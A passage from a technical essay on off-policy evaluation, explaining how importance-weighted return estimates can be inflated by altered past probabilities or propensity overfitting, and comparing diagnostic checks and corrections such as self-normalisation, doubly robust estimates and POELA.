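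Shared parameters can do harm sooner, because a change that lowers $p$ may also lower $q$, as in case D. The false gain does harm even if old conditions never return and $q$ is unaffected, because every later estimate divides by the recomputed past probability. When that probability falls, a poor policy can look better than a good one. Ordinary forgetting doesn't have this effect when the divisors are recorded, although it can make estimates noisier by moving the policy away from its data.

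Rolnick and colleagues note that if the available actions change, holding a model to its old action probabilities could make it perform worse.

### Prognosticator: when a lower past return is a good sign

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, by Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, presents the strongest counterexample to the idea that an objective should never favour worse past performance. Their method, Prognosticator, extends the trend in a candidate policy's estimated past returns to future episodes and adjusts the policy to maximise this forecast.

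Take three past episodes with estimated returns $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$, and fit a straight line by least squares. The average episode number is 2, and the slope of the line is $(J_3-J_1)/2$. Episode 4 comes two episodes after the average, so the forecast is

$$\hat J_4 \;=\; \frac{J_1+J_2+J_3}{3} + 2\cdot\frac{J_3-J_1}{2} \;=\; -\tfrac23 J_1 + \tfrac13 J_2 + \tfrac43 J_3 .$$

If all three estimates are 0.5, the forecast is 0.5. Lowering $J_1$ to 0.2 raises the forecast to 0.7, because the line now slopes upwards.

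This can be the right response to a changing environment. The paper gives the example of a driving system whose tyres wear down. A policy suited to worn tyres might have earned 0.2 when the tyres were new, then 0.35, then 0.5, while another policy earned a steady 0.6. Prognosticator forecasts 0.65 for the first policy and 0.6 for the second, so it ranks the first higher. A method that averages past returns with no negative weights can't rank it higher, because the first policy earned less in every past episode.

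Prognosticator divides by recorded probabilities, so $J_1$ can fall only if the candidate policy becomes less likely to take the rewarded actions logged in episode 1. The candidate policy doesn't depend on the episode number, and the agent will use the same policy in future. Changing the forecast on a fixed log therefore requires changing the policy the agent will use, whereas the optimiser in POLIS can lower the probability of past behaviour without changing future behaviour.

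Chandak and colleagues prove that the forecast is unbiased if the environment doesn't change and the estimates for different episodes are independent. The weights on the past episodes always add to 1, as −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3 do, so when a policy has the same expected return in every episode, the forecast has that expected value. The forecast also approaches the true return as the number of episodes grows. A second version, Pro-WLS, is biased but also approaches the true return.

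These results show that negative weights don't bias the forecast for a fixed policy in a stable environment. In a changing environment, a trend may not continue, and a forecast may become biased once an optimiser has maximised it. The independence assumption fails when earlier data determine later policies, as they do in Prognosticator's training. Chandak and colleagues expect the theorems to hold there too, but haven't proved it. The forecast can also be noisy. Its variance is seven times that of the plain average of the three estimates if they are independent and equally variable.

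The experiments tested Prognosticator on three simulated tasks: insulin dosing for a patient whose body changes, product recommendations for a user with seasonal interests, and reaching a moving goal. They compared it with a method that adapts using only the latest data and one that maximises performance over all past data equally. As the recommendation and goal tasks changed faster, both versions of Prognosticator performed better than the other two methods. In the insulin task, where importance weights vary more, the basic version did about as well as training on all past data, and the other version, Pro-WLS, did best at every speed of change. When the recommendation and goal tasks didn't change, training equally on all past data worked best.

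The scores measure rewards earned in the simulators, so an inflated forecast can't explain them. But they are the best results from 2,000 combinations of settings for each algorithm and task, and an agent with only one run of experience would find such a search difficult. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of negative weights. Straight-line trends, which produce negative weights, did poorly in the recommendation task, whereas more flexible curves did well. Shimizu and colleagues argue that extrapolating from the episode number alone can cause large bias, and that dividing the data into many periods leaves too little in each.

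### Telling a real trend from a manufactured one

A low estimate of past return supports a rising trend only if the policy's actions would have earned less at the time. It doesn't support one if the estimate is low because the log lacks those actions, or if the forecast depends on divisors that training has changed.

The simplest test is to recalculate the forecast with the recorded divisors. A trend in real returns doesn't depend on altered divisors, so it should still appear.

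Recording the divisors does not solve the problem of missing data. Suppose a new policy would never have taken the actions logged in episode 1. Its estimated return there falls from 0.5 to zero, and the straight-line forecast rises to 0.83, although nobody knows what the new actions would have earned. Pro-WLS guards against this by fitting the trend to the returns the agent received and weighting each episode by its importance weight. Episode 1 then drops out of the fit, and if the agent received 0.5 in each of the other two episodes, the forecast stays at 0.5. An inspector using the basic version should look for early episodes with weights near zero and leave them out, or replay them if a simulator is available.

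The trend should also predict an episode that wasn't used to fit it. For the tyre policy, a line through the first two returns, 0.2 and 0.35, correctly predicts 0.5 for the third. For the sequence 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, the same method predicts 0.8, which is 0.3 too high, so there is little reason to trust the earlier forecast of 0.7. The policy must not be trained on the test episode either, because an optimiser could then fit the policy to it. When returns are noisy, one correct prediction is weak evidence, so the inspector should repeat the test on several later episodes before relying on the forecast.

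## Reading the warning signs in the weights

Some checks use only the weights and rewards that the program already has when it calculates the estimate, so they take less work than replaying a model or testing a forecast on later episodes. These checks miss different problems, as we can see by running them on the four cases: A (start), B (honest gain), C (false gain) and D (joint decline).

### An impossible estimate

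The simplest check is to compare the estimate with the range of possible rewards, which is 0 to 1 in the four-case example. This detects the false gain in case C, where the estimate of 2.5 is above the range, but misses the decline in case D, where the estimate of 0.5 is within it.

The POLIS estimate adds up rewards over $\beta$ future steps, so with $\gamma = 1$ its limits are $\beta$ times the smallest and largest possible reward. Comparing the estimate with these limits is a weak check when typical rewards are far below the largest one. If the average reward is 0.01 and the largest is 1, the estimate can grow a hundredfold before it exceeds the upper limit. In the dam task, where no reward is positive, the estimate can't rise above zero however wrong the divisors are.

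False alarms also occur because a weighted estimate from a finite log can leave the range of rewards even when the past probabilities are correct, as Swaminathan and Joachims point out in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. In case B, each good entry has a weight of 1.8, so the estimate exceeds 1 whenever good entries make up more than 56 percent of the log. The chance of this is about 14 percent with 100 entries and 0.02 percent with 1,000.

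The check has to use the ordinary estimate, because a self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of logged rewards and always stays within their range. In case C it equals 0.9, as in case B, although the true return is 0.5.

### The mean weight

Suppose the true past probabilities are $b(a)$, but the program divides by recomputed ones, $\hat b(a)$. The expected value of the mean weight is then

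$$\mathbb{E}[\bar w] \;=\; \sum_a b(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat b(a)}.$$

If $\hat b$ equals $b$, the two cancel and the expected value is 1, as shown earlier, so a mean weight far from 1 is a warning. On the four-case log, it is

$$\bar w \;=\; 1 + \frac{(0.5-p)(q-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

In cases A and B, $p$ is still 0.5, so the mean weight is 1. In case C, it is 1 + 0.4 × 0.4/0.09 = 2.78. In case D, it is 1 again because $q$ equals $p$. The mean weight differs from 1 only if both the past probability $p$ is wrong and the future probability $q$ differs from $p$. It can also fall below 1, as when $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, which gives 0.81.

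In POLIS the weights $w_t$ should add up to $\beta$ instead of averaging 1, because the divisor is a sum. If the current hyper-policy produced the draws, adding the expected weights over the log puts the same discounted mixture above and below the line. It cancels, leaving the integral of the future densities, which is 1 for each of the $\beta$ future steps. (With $\gamma$ below 1, the total is $\sum_s \gamma^{\,s-T-1}$.)

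Sampling noise determines how far the mean weight must be from 1 to count as a warning sign. If the entries are independent, the standard error of the mean weight is the standard deviation of the weights divided by the square root of the number of entries. In case B the standard deviation is 0.8, so a tolerance of two standard errors is ±0.16 with 100 entries and ±0.05 with 1,000. Four entries are too few to be conclusive even in case C. If the past probability of the good action really had been 0.1, a log of four entries would still contain at least two good actions about 5 percent of the time.

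A smaller false gain takes a larger log to detect. In the earlier example where $p$ and $q$ moved freely, $p$ was 0.4 and $q$ was 0.6 after one gradient step. The estimate was already a quarter too high, but the mean weight was 1.08, only 0.08 above its expected value. That difference reaches two standard errors only with about 100 entries.

With more than two actions, errors in the weights can cancel in their mean. Suppose an old policy chose each of three actions a third of the time, and only action 1 earns a reward, which is 1. A new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0. If training changes the recomputed past probabilities to 1/6, 4/9 and 7/18, the weights are 1.2, 1.8 and 0. Their mean is still 1, but the estimated return is 0.4, twice the true return of 0.2.

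### Trying other policies in the numerator

In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues used the mean weight to check the recorded probabilities in a log of more than 103 million advertisements from the company Criteo, each showing one to six products. The mean weight should be 1 for any new policy, so they didn't need a trained one. They mixed the old policy with one that chose products uniformly at random, and increased the random share in steps.

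The same idea can reveal case D, where the weights in the original estimate are all 1. An inspector can replace the numerator with a fixed test policy that chooses each action half the time. The good entries then get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the bad ones 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the mean is 2.78, compared with 1 in case A. This check needs no recorded probabilities. Trying several test policies can expose errors that cancel under the trained one. In the three-action example, a test policy that always takes action 1 has a mean weight of 2. For POLIS, the numerator can be any fixed distribution over the policy parameters that the log covers, and the weights should then add up to 1.

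Lefortier and colleagues' results also show how badly noise can distort the check. Under the fully random policy, the mean weight was 0.982 for advertisements with one product and 0.373 for those with five. The 99 percent confidence interval for the second figure was only ±0.115. The recorded probabilities weren't necessarily wrong. A random policy often picks combinations that the old policy almost never showed, and most of these were missing from the log. The interval was too narrow because the calculation couldn't include the enormous weights those missing combinations would have had. Lefortier and colleagues compared learning methods only on advertisements with one product.

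The headline example has the same problem. If the old policy showed headline C once in 10,000 visits and the new one would show it 60 percent of the time, a log of 1,000 visits has a 90 percent chance of containing no C. When C is missing, the mean weight is about 0.4, even with perfect records. A mean well below 1 is therefore often a sign of missing actions, whereas the POLIS failure more often pushes the mean above 1.

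### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is meant to say how many draws from the new policy would be as informative as the weighted log. The usual formula is

$$\mathrm{ESS} \;=\; \frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}.$$

It equals the number of entries $N$ when all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates.

In case B the weights are 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Their sum is 4 and the sum of their squares is 6.56, so the effective sample size is 4²/6.56 = 2.44. In case C the weights are 5, 5, 0.56 and 0.56, and the effective sample size is again 2.44 because every weight is 2.78 times the corresponding weight in case B, which multiplies the numerator and denominator equally. The effective sample size depends only on the ratios between the weights, and in both cases a good entry has nine times the weight of a bad one. Cases A and D both have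 an effective sample size of 4, the maximum for four entries.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) gives other reasons to doubt the formula. The formula ignores the rewards, although the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another. Its value also can't fall below 1, even when the estimate's true variance is infinite. Case B shows how rough the formula is. It gives $0.61N$ for both the ordinary and the self-normalised estimate. In a large log, however, the ordinary estimate has the same variance as one from $N/9$ draws from the new policy, while the self-normalised estimate does as well as one from about $2.8N$ draws.

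The effective sample size (ESS) is still useful for setting the tolerance of the mean-weight check, because the standard error of the mean weight, as a fraction of the mean, is roughly $\sqrt{1/\mathrm{ESS} - 1/N}$, where $N$ is the number of log entries. With 500 entries and an effective sample size of 50, the standard error is about 13 percent of the mean, so a mean weight of 1.2 wouldn't be surprising.

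### A few very large weights

The standard error is unreliable if a few very large weights dominate the log, or if such weights are likely but happen to be missing from it. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, test for this by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights. Its estimated shape parameter, $\hat k$, describes how slowly the tail decays. A value of 0.5 or more suggests that the weights behave as if their variance were infinite, and a value of 1 or more suggests that they behave as if their mean were infinite too.

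The fit uses the largest 20 percent of the $N$ weights or the largest $3\sqrt N$, whichever is fewer. For a POLIS log of 500 steps, that is about 67 weights. The recommended upper limit for $\hat k$ is $1 - 1/\log_{10} N$, which is 0.63 for 500 entries and 0.67 for 1,000. In a worked example from the statistical software project Stan, 400 draws have a $\hat k$ of 0.64, above their limit of 0.62, and the guide estimates that more than 560 draws would be needed. These limits apply to estimates that replace the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted curve, so an unsmoothed estimate needs more caution.

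Vehtari and colleagues also multiply each weight by the quantity being averaged and fit the tail of the distribution of these products. For return estimates, that quantity is the reward, so both tails matter if rewards can be negative.

But $\hat k$ can't separate case B from case C, however large the log is. As *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) notes, multiplying either probability distribution by a constant leaves $\hat k$ unchanged. A simpler measure, the largest weight's share of the total, can't separate them either, because it is 0.45 in both cases. A high $\hat k$ means that the log is too small or too different from the new policy to support the estimate, but a low one doesn't show that the divisors are right.

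### What training software reports

Software for training language models already calculates many of these quantities. The sample code in verl's documentation warns when the mean weight is below 0.5 or above 2, when the effective sample size is under 30 percent of the batch, or when the standard deviation of the weights is above 1. Of the four cases, the limits on the mean and standard deviation would flag case C, and the limit on effective sample size would flag none.

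Fixed limits can be too loose for a large log. After two gradient steps in the example where $p$ and $q$ moved freely, the estimate was 1.71, which no policy could earn, but the mean weight was only 1.88 and wouldn't trigger the warning. The standard deviation of 1.5 would trigger it, but a large, legitimate change in policy can also produce a high standard deviation.

Normally, verl computes its weights by dividing by the sampler's recorded probabilities, so a warning based on those weights doesn't mean that training has lowered the recorded probabilities. The documentation suggests checking whether the program passed them on correctly and whether the sampling and training policies have diverged.

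The inspector also needs the raw weights. verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)* describes its reported mean, maximum and minimum as calculated after clipping. With a cap of 2, the weights in case C become 2, 2, 0.56 and 0.56, and their mean falls from 2.78 to 1.28, which makes the problem much harder to see. An optional setting in verl rescales each batch of weights to a mean of 1, so the mean no longer gives any warning.

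### Comparing recorded and recomputed probabilities

If the system recorded its past probabilities, the inspector can compare them with the recomputed ones. The average of log(recorded/recomputed) over the logged data is zero in cases A and B. In cases C and D it is 0.51, the same as the KL divergence calculated earlier for past dates. For a POLIS divisor, the inspector compares $D_t$ with the recorded mixture $D_t^{\text{rec}}$.

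swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch* describes a similar measure in another library for training language models. It is positive when the trained model gives a text a lower probability than the sampler recorded. But in ordinary language-model training, where the model has no date as input, a difference from the recorded probability may simply be the intended change in policy. It becomes a fault when the program uses the changed probability as the divisor.

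The numerical mismatch between sampling and training software, which *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* also documents, can cause false alarms here. The system should therefore measure this mismatch once before training changes the model, and the inspector should look for growth beyond that baseline.

### Splitting the change in each weight

Since a weight is a fraction, the change in its logarithm splits exactly into two parts:

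$$\Delta\log w_t \;=\; \Delta\log(\text{numerator}) \;-\; \Delta\log(\text{divisor}).$$

For the good entries in case B, the log weight rises by 0.59, all from the numerator. In case C it rises by 1.61, all from the fall in the divisor. In case D, the numerator contributes −1.61 and the divisor +1.61, so the weight doesn't change, and an inspector who looked only at the total would miss two large changes.

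This method needs only a copy of the parameters from before training, with no recorded probabilities, but it misses any damage done in earlier rounds. A POLIS log of 500 steps spans about ten rounds. Using the recorded mixture as the starting point for the divisor avoids missing that earlier damage.

The split should be made separately for well-rewarded and poorly rewarded entries. In case C, the divisors of the poorly rewarded entries have risen, so averaging over all four entries would shrink the divisor's contribution from 1.61 to 0.51.

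### Why held-out data give false comfort

Testing on held-out data, a standard guard against overfitting, doesn't help if the program scores those data with the same altered divisors. Suppose we divide the four-case log into two halves, each with one good and one bad entry, and train only on one half. If training lowers the recomputed past probability of the good action to 0.1, that value applies to both halves. With $q$ at 0.5, the estimate is 2.5 on both the training half and the held-out half.

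The inflation carries over to held-out data because the same parameters supply the divisors for every entry. Held-out data can reveal overfitting to the training entries, but not this error, and the close agreement between the training and held-out estimates makes the result look more reliable. Choosing among trained versions by their held-out estimates could even favour the one whose divisors fell furthest.

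Lefortier and colleagues split their data randomly into thirds for training, choosing settings and testing, and scored the policies with recorded probabilities. In case C, the same approach would give the correct value of 0.5 on the held-out half. The mean-weight check also works on held-out data, because the mean weight there is again 2.78.

### The checks side by side

The table applies to a log with the same proportions as the four-case example but enough entries to rule out chance, so it shows the effective sample size as a share of the log.

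| Check | A: start | B: honest gain | C: false gain | D: joint decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (possible range 0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5, flagged | 0.5, missed |
| Mean weight | 1 | 1 | 2.78, flagged | 1, missed |
| Mean weight with a 50–50 test policy | 1 | 1 | 2.78, flagged | 2.78, flagged |
| Effective sample size | 100% | 61% | 61%, same as B | 100%, missed |
| Good action's past probability, recorded → recomputed | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.1, flagged | 0.5 → 0.1, flagged |
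| Numerator's part of the change, good entries | 0 | +0.59 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Divisor's part of the change, good entries | 0 | 0 | +1.61, flagged | +1.61, flagged |

An inspector could use the checks in this order:

1. Collect the raw weights, before any clipping or rescaling, and calculate the ordinary estimate. If it lies more than two standard errors outside the possible range, stop using it until you find the cause.
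2. Calculate the effective sample size and $\hat k$. If $\hat k$ is above its limit, the log can't settle the matter. A mean weight near 1 is then weak reassurance, and one below 1 may only reflect missing actions. Collect more data or use replay.
3. Otherwise, calculate the mean weight for the trained policy and for a few fixed test policies that the log covers well. Treat a difference from 1 of more than two standard errors as a warning, and allow a wider margin if neighbouring entries are similar or if you try many test policies.
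4. Compare the recorded and recomputed probabilities and subtract the baseline gap. If there are no records, split the change in the weights using the parameters saved before training.
5. If the divisors have changed, recalculate the estimate and the mean weight with the recorded probabilities. If the mean weight is still far from 1, look for faulty records, missing actions or propensity overfitting, which can move it even when the past probabilities are correct.
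6. If every check passes but the system has no recorded probabilities, compare the current model's past return with the rewards the agent earned, using replay if possible. A change from an earlier round of training can escape the split in step 4, and a small one can escape the mean-weight check.

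## The overestimate that remains when past probabilities are fixed

An optimiser that can't lower the divisors can still change the future probabilities in the numerators. In a small log, some numerators give a very high estimate by chance, and an optimiser tends to find them. Swaminathan and Joachims named this propensity overfitting.

### A small log with correct divisors

The example uses losses instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better. There are $k$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs. The loss is −2 if the output equals the input and −1 otherwise. The old policy picks outputs uniformly at random, so every past probability is $1/k$. The best policy copies the input, and its true loss is −2.

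If no input appears twice in the log, a rule can repeat the logged output for each logged input. It gives every logged output a probability of 1, so every weight is $1/(1/k) = k$. Since every logged loss is −1 or −2, the estimated loss is $-k$ or lower.

With $k = 100$, a log of 10 entries has a 63 percent chance of containing 10 different inputs. The rule that repeats the logged outputs then has an estimated loss of −100 or lower, although no output can have a loss below −2, and its true loss may be close to −1. The best rule has a 90 percent chance of getting an estimate of 0, because all its weights are zero when none of the ten random outputs equals its input. Even when inputs repeat, some rule has an estimated loss of $-kl/n$ or lower, where $n$ is the number of entries in the log and $l$ is the number of different inputs.

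Adding 2 to every loss doesn't change which rule is best, but it reverses the optimiser's incentive. The losses are now 0 and 1, so giving probability to a logged output can never lower the estimated loss. A rule that gives every logged output zero probability has weights of zero and an estimated loss of 0, which is also the true loss of the best rule. Many rules do this, and most of them have a true loss close to 1.

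The same happens with rewards, with the signs reversed. In the POLIS dam task, where no reward is positive, a hyper-policy could bring the estimate close to zero by moving its future distribution away from every logged draw, even if the divisors were recorded. With positive rewards, it could raise the estimate by centring the future distribution on a well-rewarded draw and shrinking the standard deviation, because a normal distribution's density at its mean grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks. Liotet and colleagues include their variance penalty to keep the hyper-policy from overfitting the log.

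### Dividing by the sum of the weights

In both versions of the example, the mean weight is far from its expected value of 1. It is $k$ for the rule that repeats the log and 0 for a rule that avoids it. Swaminathan and Joachims use this fact to correct the estimate. If $w$ is the weight and $\delta$ the loss, the true loss of a fixed policy is

$$R \;=\; \mathbb{E}[w\,\delta] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\delta]}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

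because dividing by 1 changes nothing. Replacing both expectations with averages over the log gives the self-normalised estimate:

$$\hat R_{\text{SN}} \;=\; \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\delta_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

This is a weighted average of the logged losses, so it always lies within their range. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the estimate, which removes the incentive to avoid the logged actions. In the example, the rule that repeats the log now gets −1 if none of the ten outputs equals its input, and −1.1 if one does. The best rule gets exactly −2 if the log contains at least one match. Otherwise its weights are all zero and its estimate is undefined, which is reasonable because the log contains no information about it.

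The bias introduced by self-normalising disappears as the log grows, provided the old policy could have chosen every output, and the variance can fall greatly. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports that, for simulated rankings of 14 items, self-normalising one importance-weighted estimate raised its squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut its variance from 314 to 6.5.

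Swaminathan and Joachims tested the method on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. They trained an old policy on 5 percent of the labelled data, let it label the training items four times, and recorded its choices, their probabilities and the number of wrong labels. They then trained two learners on this log. The learners differed only in the estimate they used, and both limited the weights and penalised variance. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs.

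| Dataset (possible labels) | Old policy | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalised estimate | Trained on all the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (6) | 1.511 | 1.200 | 1.045 | 0.657 |
| Yeast (14) | 5.577 | 4.520 | 3.876 | 2.830 |
| TMC (22) | 3.442 | 2.152 | 2.072 | 1.187 |
| LYRL (4) | 1.459 | 0.914 | 0.799 | 0.222 |

The ordinary estimate did this well only when the losses were negative. When they were shifted to be positive, the learner gave the actions in the TMC log so little probability that its mean weight was 0.000, and it got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong, compared with about 11 for random guessing. With negative losses, its mean weight was 2.80. The self-normalised learner had a mean weight of 0.94 and got about 2.07 labels wrong with either sign. Without the variance penalty, though, it got 3.61 labels wrong on TMC, which is worse than the old policy.

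More recent work suggests that another correction is better for evaluating a fixed policy. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, subtract a baseline $\beta$ from every reward before weighting it, then add the baseline back:

$$\hat J_\beta \;=\; \beta + \frac1N\sum_t w_t\,(r_t-\beta).$$

Jeunen and Gupta prove that in a large log the self-normalised estimate behaves as if the baseline $\beta$ were the policy's true return. The baseline that minimises the variance is $\mathrm{Cov}(w, wr)/\mathrm{Var}(w)$, which is usually different. In case B of the four-case example, the true return is 0.9 but the best baseline is 1.125. With that baseline, each good entry contributes 1.125 − 1.8 × 0.125 = 0.9 and each bad entry contributes 1.125 − 0.2 × 1.125 = 0.9, so the estimate is exactly right however many of each the log contains.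 This result depends on having only two actions with fixed rewards. For very small logs, Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a good default. Their proof is about evaluating a given policy, so it doesn't show that an optimiser could safely maximise the estimate.

### Self-normalising with altered divisors

If training can change the past probabilities, self-normalising doesn't correct the estimate, which is 0.9 in both case B and case C. The formula for the four-case log explains why:

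$$\frac{q/p}{q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)} \;=\; \frac{\theta}{1+\theta}, \qquad \theta \;=\; \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the odds of the good action in the future divided by its odds in the past. In case B, the future odds are 9 to 1 and the past odds are even. In case C, the future odds are even and the past odds are 1 to 9. Both cases give $\theta = 9$, but only the policy in case B will earn 0.9.

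The self-normalised estimate also keeps the incentive to lower $p$. At the start, its slopes with respect to $q$ and $p$ are +1 and −1, as for the ordinary estimate, but the false gain now has a limit. Lowering $p$ to 0.01 with $q$ at 0.5 brings the estimate to 0.99 instead of 25. Because 0.99 is a possible return, the estimate alone does not reveal the error, so a program that reports it should also report the mean weight.

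Subtracting a baseline doesn't always remove the overestimate. In case C, if the program calculates the best baseline from the variance and covariance of the logged weights, the estimate is 0.5, which is correct, but this also depends on having only two actions. In the earlier three-action example, the altered weights of 1.2, 1.8 and 0 average 1, so the baseline cancels out and the estimate is always 0.4, although the true return is 0.2.

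*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bounded estimate that did better than the self-normalised one in its experiments, especially when the model of past behaviour was misspecified. This is encouraging for cases where past probabilities were estimated afterwards, but it isn't evidence about cases where an optimiser has altered them to raise the return estimate.

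### Two degenerate solutions in machine translation

Self-normalising can also lead an optimiser to a bad policy when every past probability is correct. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) studied systems that learn from users' ratings of past translations. Companies usually show users only the translation that their system considers best, so the past probability of every logged translation is 1. Training cannot lower these probabilities, and the estimate is the average of each reward multiplied by the new policy's probability of that translation.

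They prove that if the rewards are positive, this estimate is highest when the new policy gives every logged translation a probability of 1. The same is true of the ordinary importance-weighted estimate. Raising the probability of a logged translation always adds to the sum, whether users rated it 0.9 or 0.1. An optimiser can therefore reach the maximum by copying the old system, including its mistakes.

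Self-normalising prevents this, because giving more weight to a poor translation takes weight away from the good ones. But Lawrence and colleagues prove that the self-normalised estimate has its own degenerate maximum. Suppose the log has translations of three sentences, with rewards of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2. If the new policy gives each a probability of 1, the estimate is 0.65. Lowering the worst translation's probability to zero raises the estimate to 0.875. Doing the same to the 0.85 translation, which is almost as good as the best, raises it to 0.9, the highest value possible. The estimate is then 0.9 for any probability above zero that the policy gives the remaining translation.

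Stopping training early, when validation results are best, can keep a policy from reaching this extreme. But when the probability of a logged translation falls, the lost probability must go to other translations of the same sentence, and nothing in the estimate prevents it from going to worse ones.

### Adding a reward model

Lawrence and colleagues solve this problem with a model that predicts the reward of any translation, including those that aren't in the log. Moving probability to an unlogged translation then raises the estimate only if the model predicts a good reward for it. They combine the model with importance weighting in a doubly robust estimate, whose standard form is

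$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} \;=\; \frac1N\sum_t\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)\,\hat r(s_t,a) \;+\; w_t\big(r_t-\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big)\right],$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. The inner sum is what the model expects the new policy to earn. The last term uses the log to correct the model's errors. For a fixed policy and a model fitted to separate data, the estimate is right on average if either the past probabilities or the reward model is correct, which explains the name.

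The translation experiments come from an earlier paper by Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler. They adapted a German–English system to transcribed TED talks and a French–English system to news, and simulated users' ratings by comparing each translation with a reference translation. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches the reference. The log contained only the old system's preferred translations.

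| Test set | Old system | Gain from self-normalising | Gain with a reward model | Gain with a scaled reward model | System trained for this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 22.76 | +0.67 | +1.41 | +2.02 | 25.58 |
| News | 25.27 | +0.94 | +1.05 | +1.13 | 28.08 |

The scaled version multiplies the predictions by a constant chosen to reduce the variance. When the old system instead chose among translations at random, with recorded probabilities, the three gains on the TED talks were 0.58, 2.04 and 2.09. The reward model therefore helped a lot on the talks but only slightly on the news. The experiments don't measure how often the degenerate solutions occurred, so part of the improvement may have other causes.

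A reward model reduces the false gain from altered divisors, but eliminates it only if the model's predictions are perfect. Suppose that in the four-case example the model predicts 0.8 for the good action, whose reward is 1, and correctly predicts 0 for the bad one. The doubly robust estimate is then $0.8q + 0.1\,q/p$. This estimate is correct at the start, at 0.5, but it rises to 0.9 in case C and still grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. If the model predicted 1.2 for the good action instead, the correction would be negative and the optimiser would gain by raising $p$.

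Using the reward model alone avoids dividing by past probabilities, but the optimiser can then exploit the model's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a treatment whose dose ranges from 0 to 1. The outcome improves steadily up to some dose and then falls to zero at the maximum. If the peak is at 0.9, a straight line fitted through the origin matches the outcome well at most doses. But the line keeps rising, so an optimiser chooses the maximum dose, where the predicted outcome is 95 percent of the best possible one and the true outcome is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because a second model fitted to new data would make the same mistake.

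Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting where no policy could do better than random assignment. Evaluation with a reward model still gave an estimated employment gain of about 60 percent. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that used data to improve a policy and reported the benefit, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. Bastani and colleagues recommend importance weighting with known past probabilities on held-out data, either alone or combined with a reward model in the doubly robust form. Errors in the reward model then add variance but no bias.

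### Leaving out the patients who do badly

An estimate from held-out data can still be misleading if the log is small. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) describes policies that score well by avoiding the treatments logged for patients who had poor outcomes. A policy can't choose which patients arrive, but it can exclude some from an importance-weighted estimate, because a patient whose logged treatment it would never give has a weight of zero.

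Suppose a log contains 100 healthier patients, who all survive, and 100 very sick ones, who all die whatever the treatment. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, every policy has a true return of 0.5. A new policy treats the healthier patients as the clinicians did, but always gives the sick ones a treatment that clinicians choose only once in 1,000 cases. There is a 90 percent chance that none of the sick patients received it. If none did, their weights are all zero and the self-normalised estimate is 1, as if everyone would survive.

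A validation log of the same size would give the same wrong answer nine times out of ten. The ordinary estimate is right here, at 0.5, only because death counts as 0. If survival counted as 0 and death as −1, the estimate would be 0 in the same logs instead of the correct −0.5. It would still be unbiased, because in the remaining logs a sick patient with a weight of 1,000 would bring it down to −5 or lower, but that helps little when there is only one log.

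In this example, the mean weight over the whole log is 0.5, which would be a warning. If the sick made up only 5 percent of patients, it would be 0.95, which could easily be chance. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill point out that the expected weight is 1 for each kind of starting patient, as well as overall. Calculated separately, the mean weight would be 1 for the healthier patients and 0 for the sick, whatever each group's share of the log.

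The problem is worse when a policy makes many decisions. If the first treatment is followed by 19 more choices between two treatments, there are 524,288 possible sequences of later treatments, so a log of a few thousand patients leaves most sequences untried. A policy can then choose a risky first treatment and follow it with a sequence that no patient in the log received. The estimate includes the patients who did well immediately after the risky treatment and omits those who went on to do badly.

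A doubly robust estimate doesn't fully solve this either, because an optimiser can favour the patients who did better than the reward model predicted. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses the problem more directly for single decisions. Where the new policy's choice has no support in the log, the method assumes the worst possible outcome instead of leaving the case out, so avoiding logged actions no longer improves the estimate.

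### Restricting a policy to actions seen nearby

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill's remedy, POELA, restricts which actions a policy may take. In situation $x$, an action is eligible only if the log contains it in a situation within distance $d$ of $x$. After each gradient step, POELA sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The policy therefore can't reduce the weight of a sick patient's record by moving probability to a treatment that no similar patient received.

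They prove that for any logged situation, the weights of the entries within distance $d$ add up to at least

$$1 - d\,L\,|A|,$$

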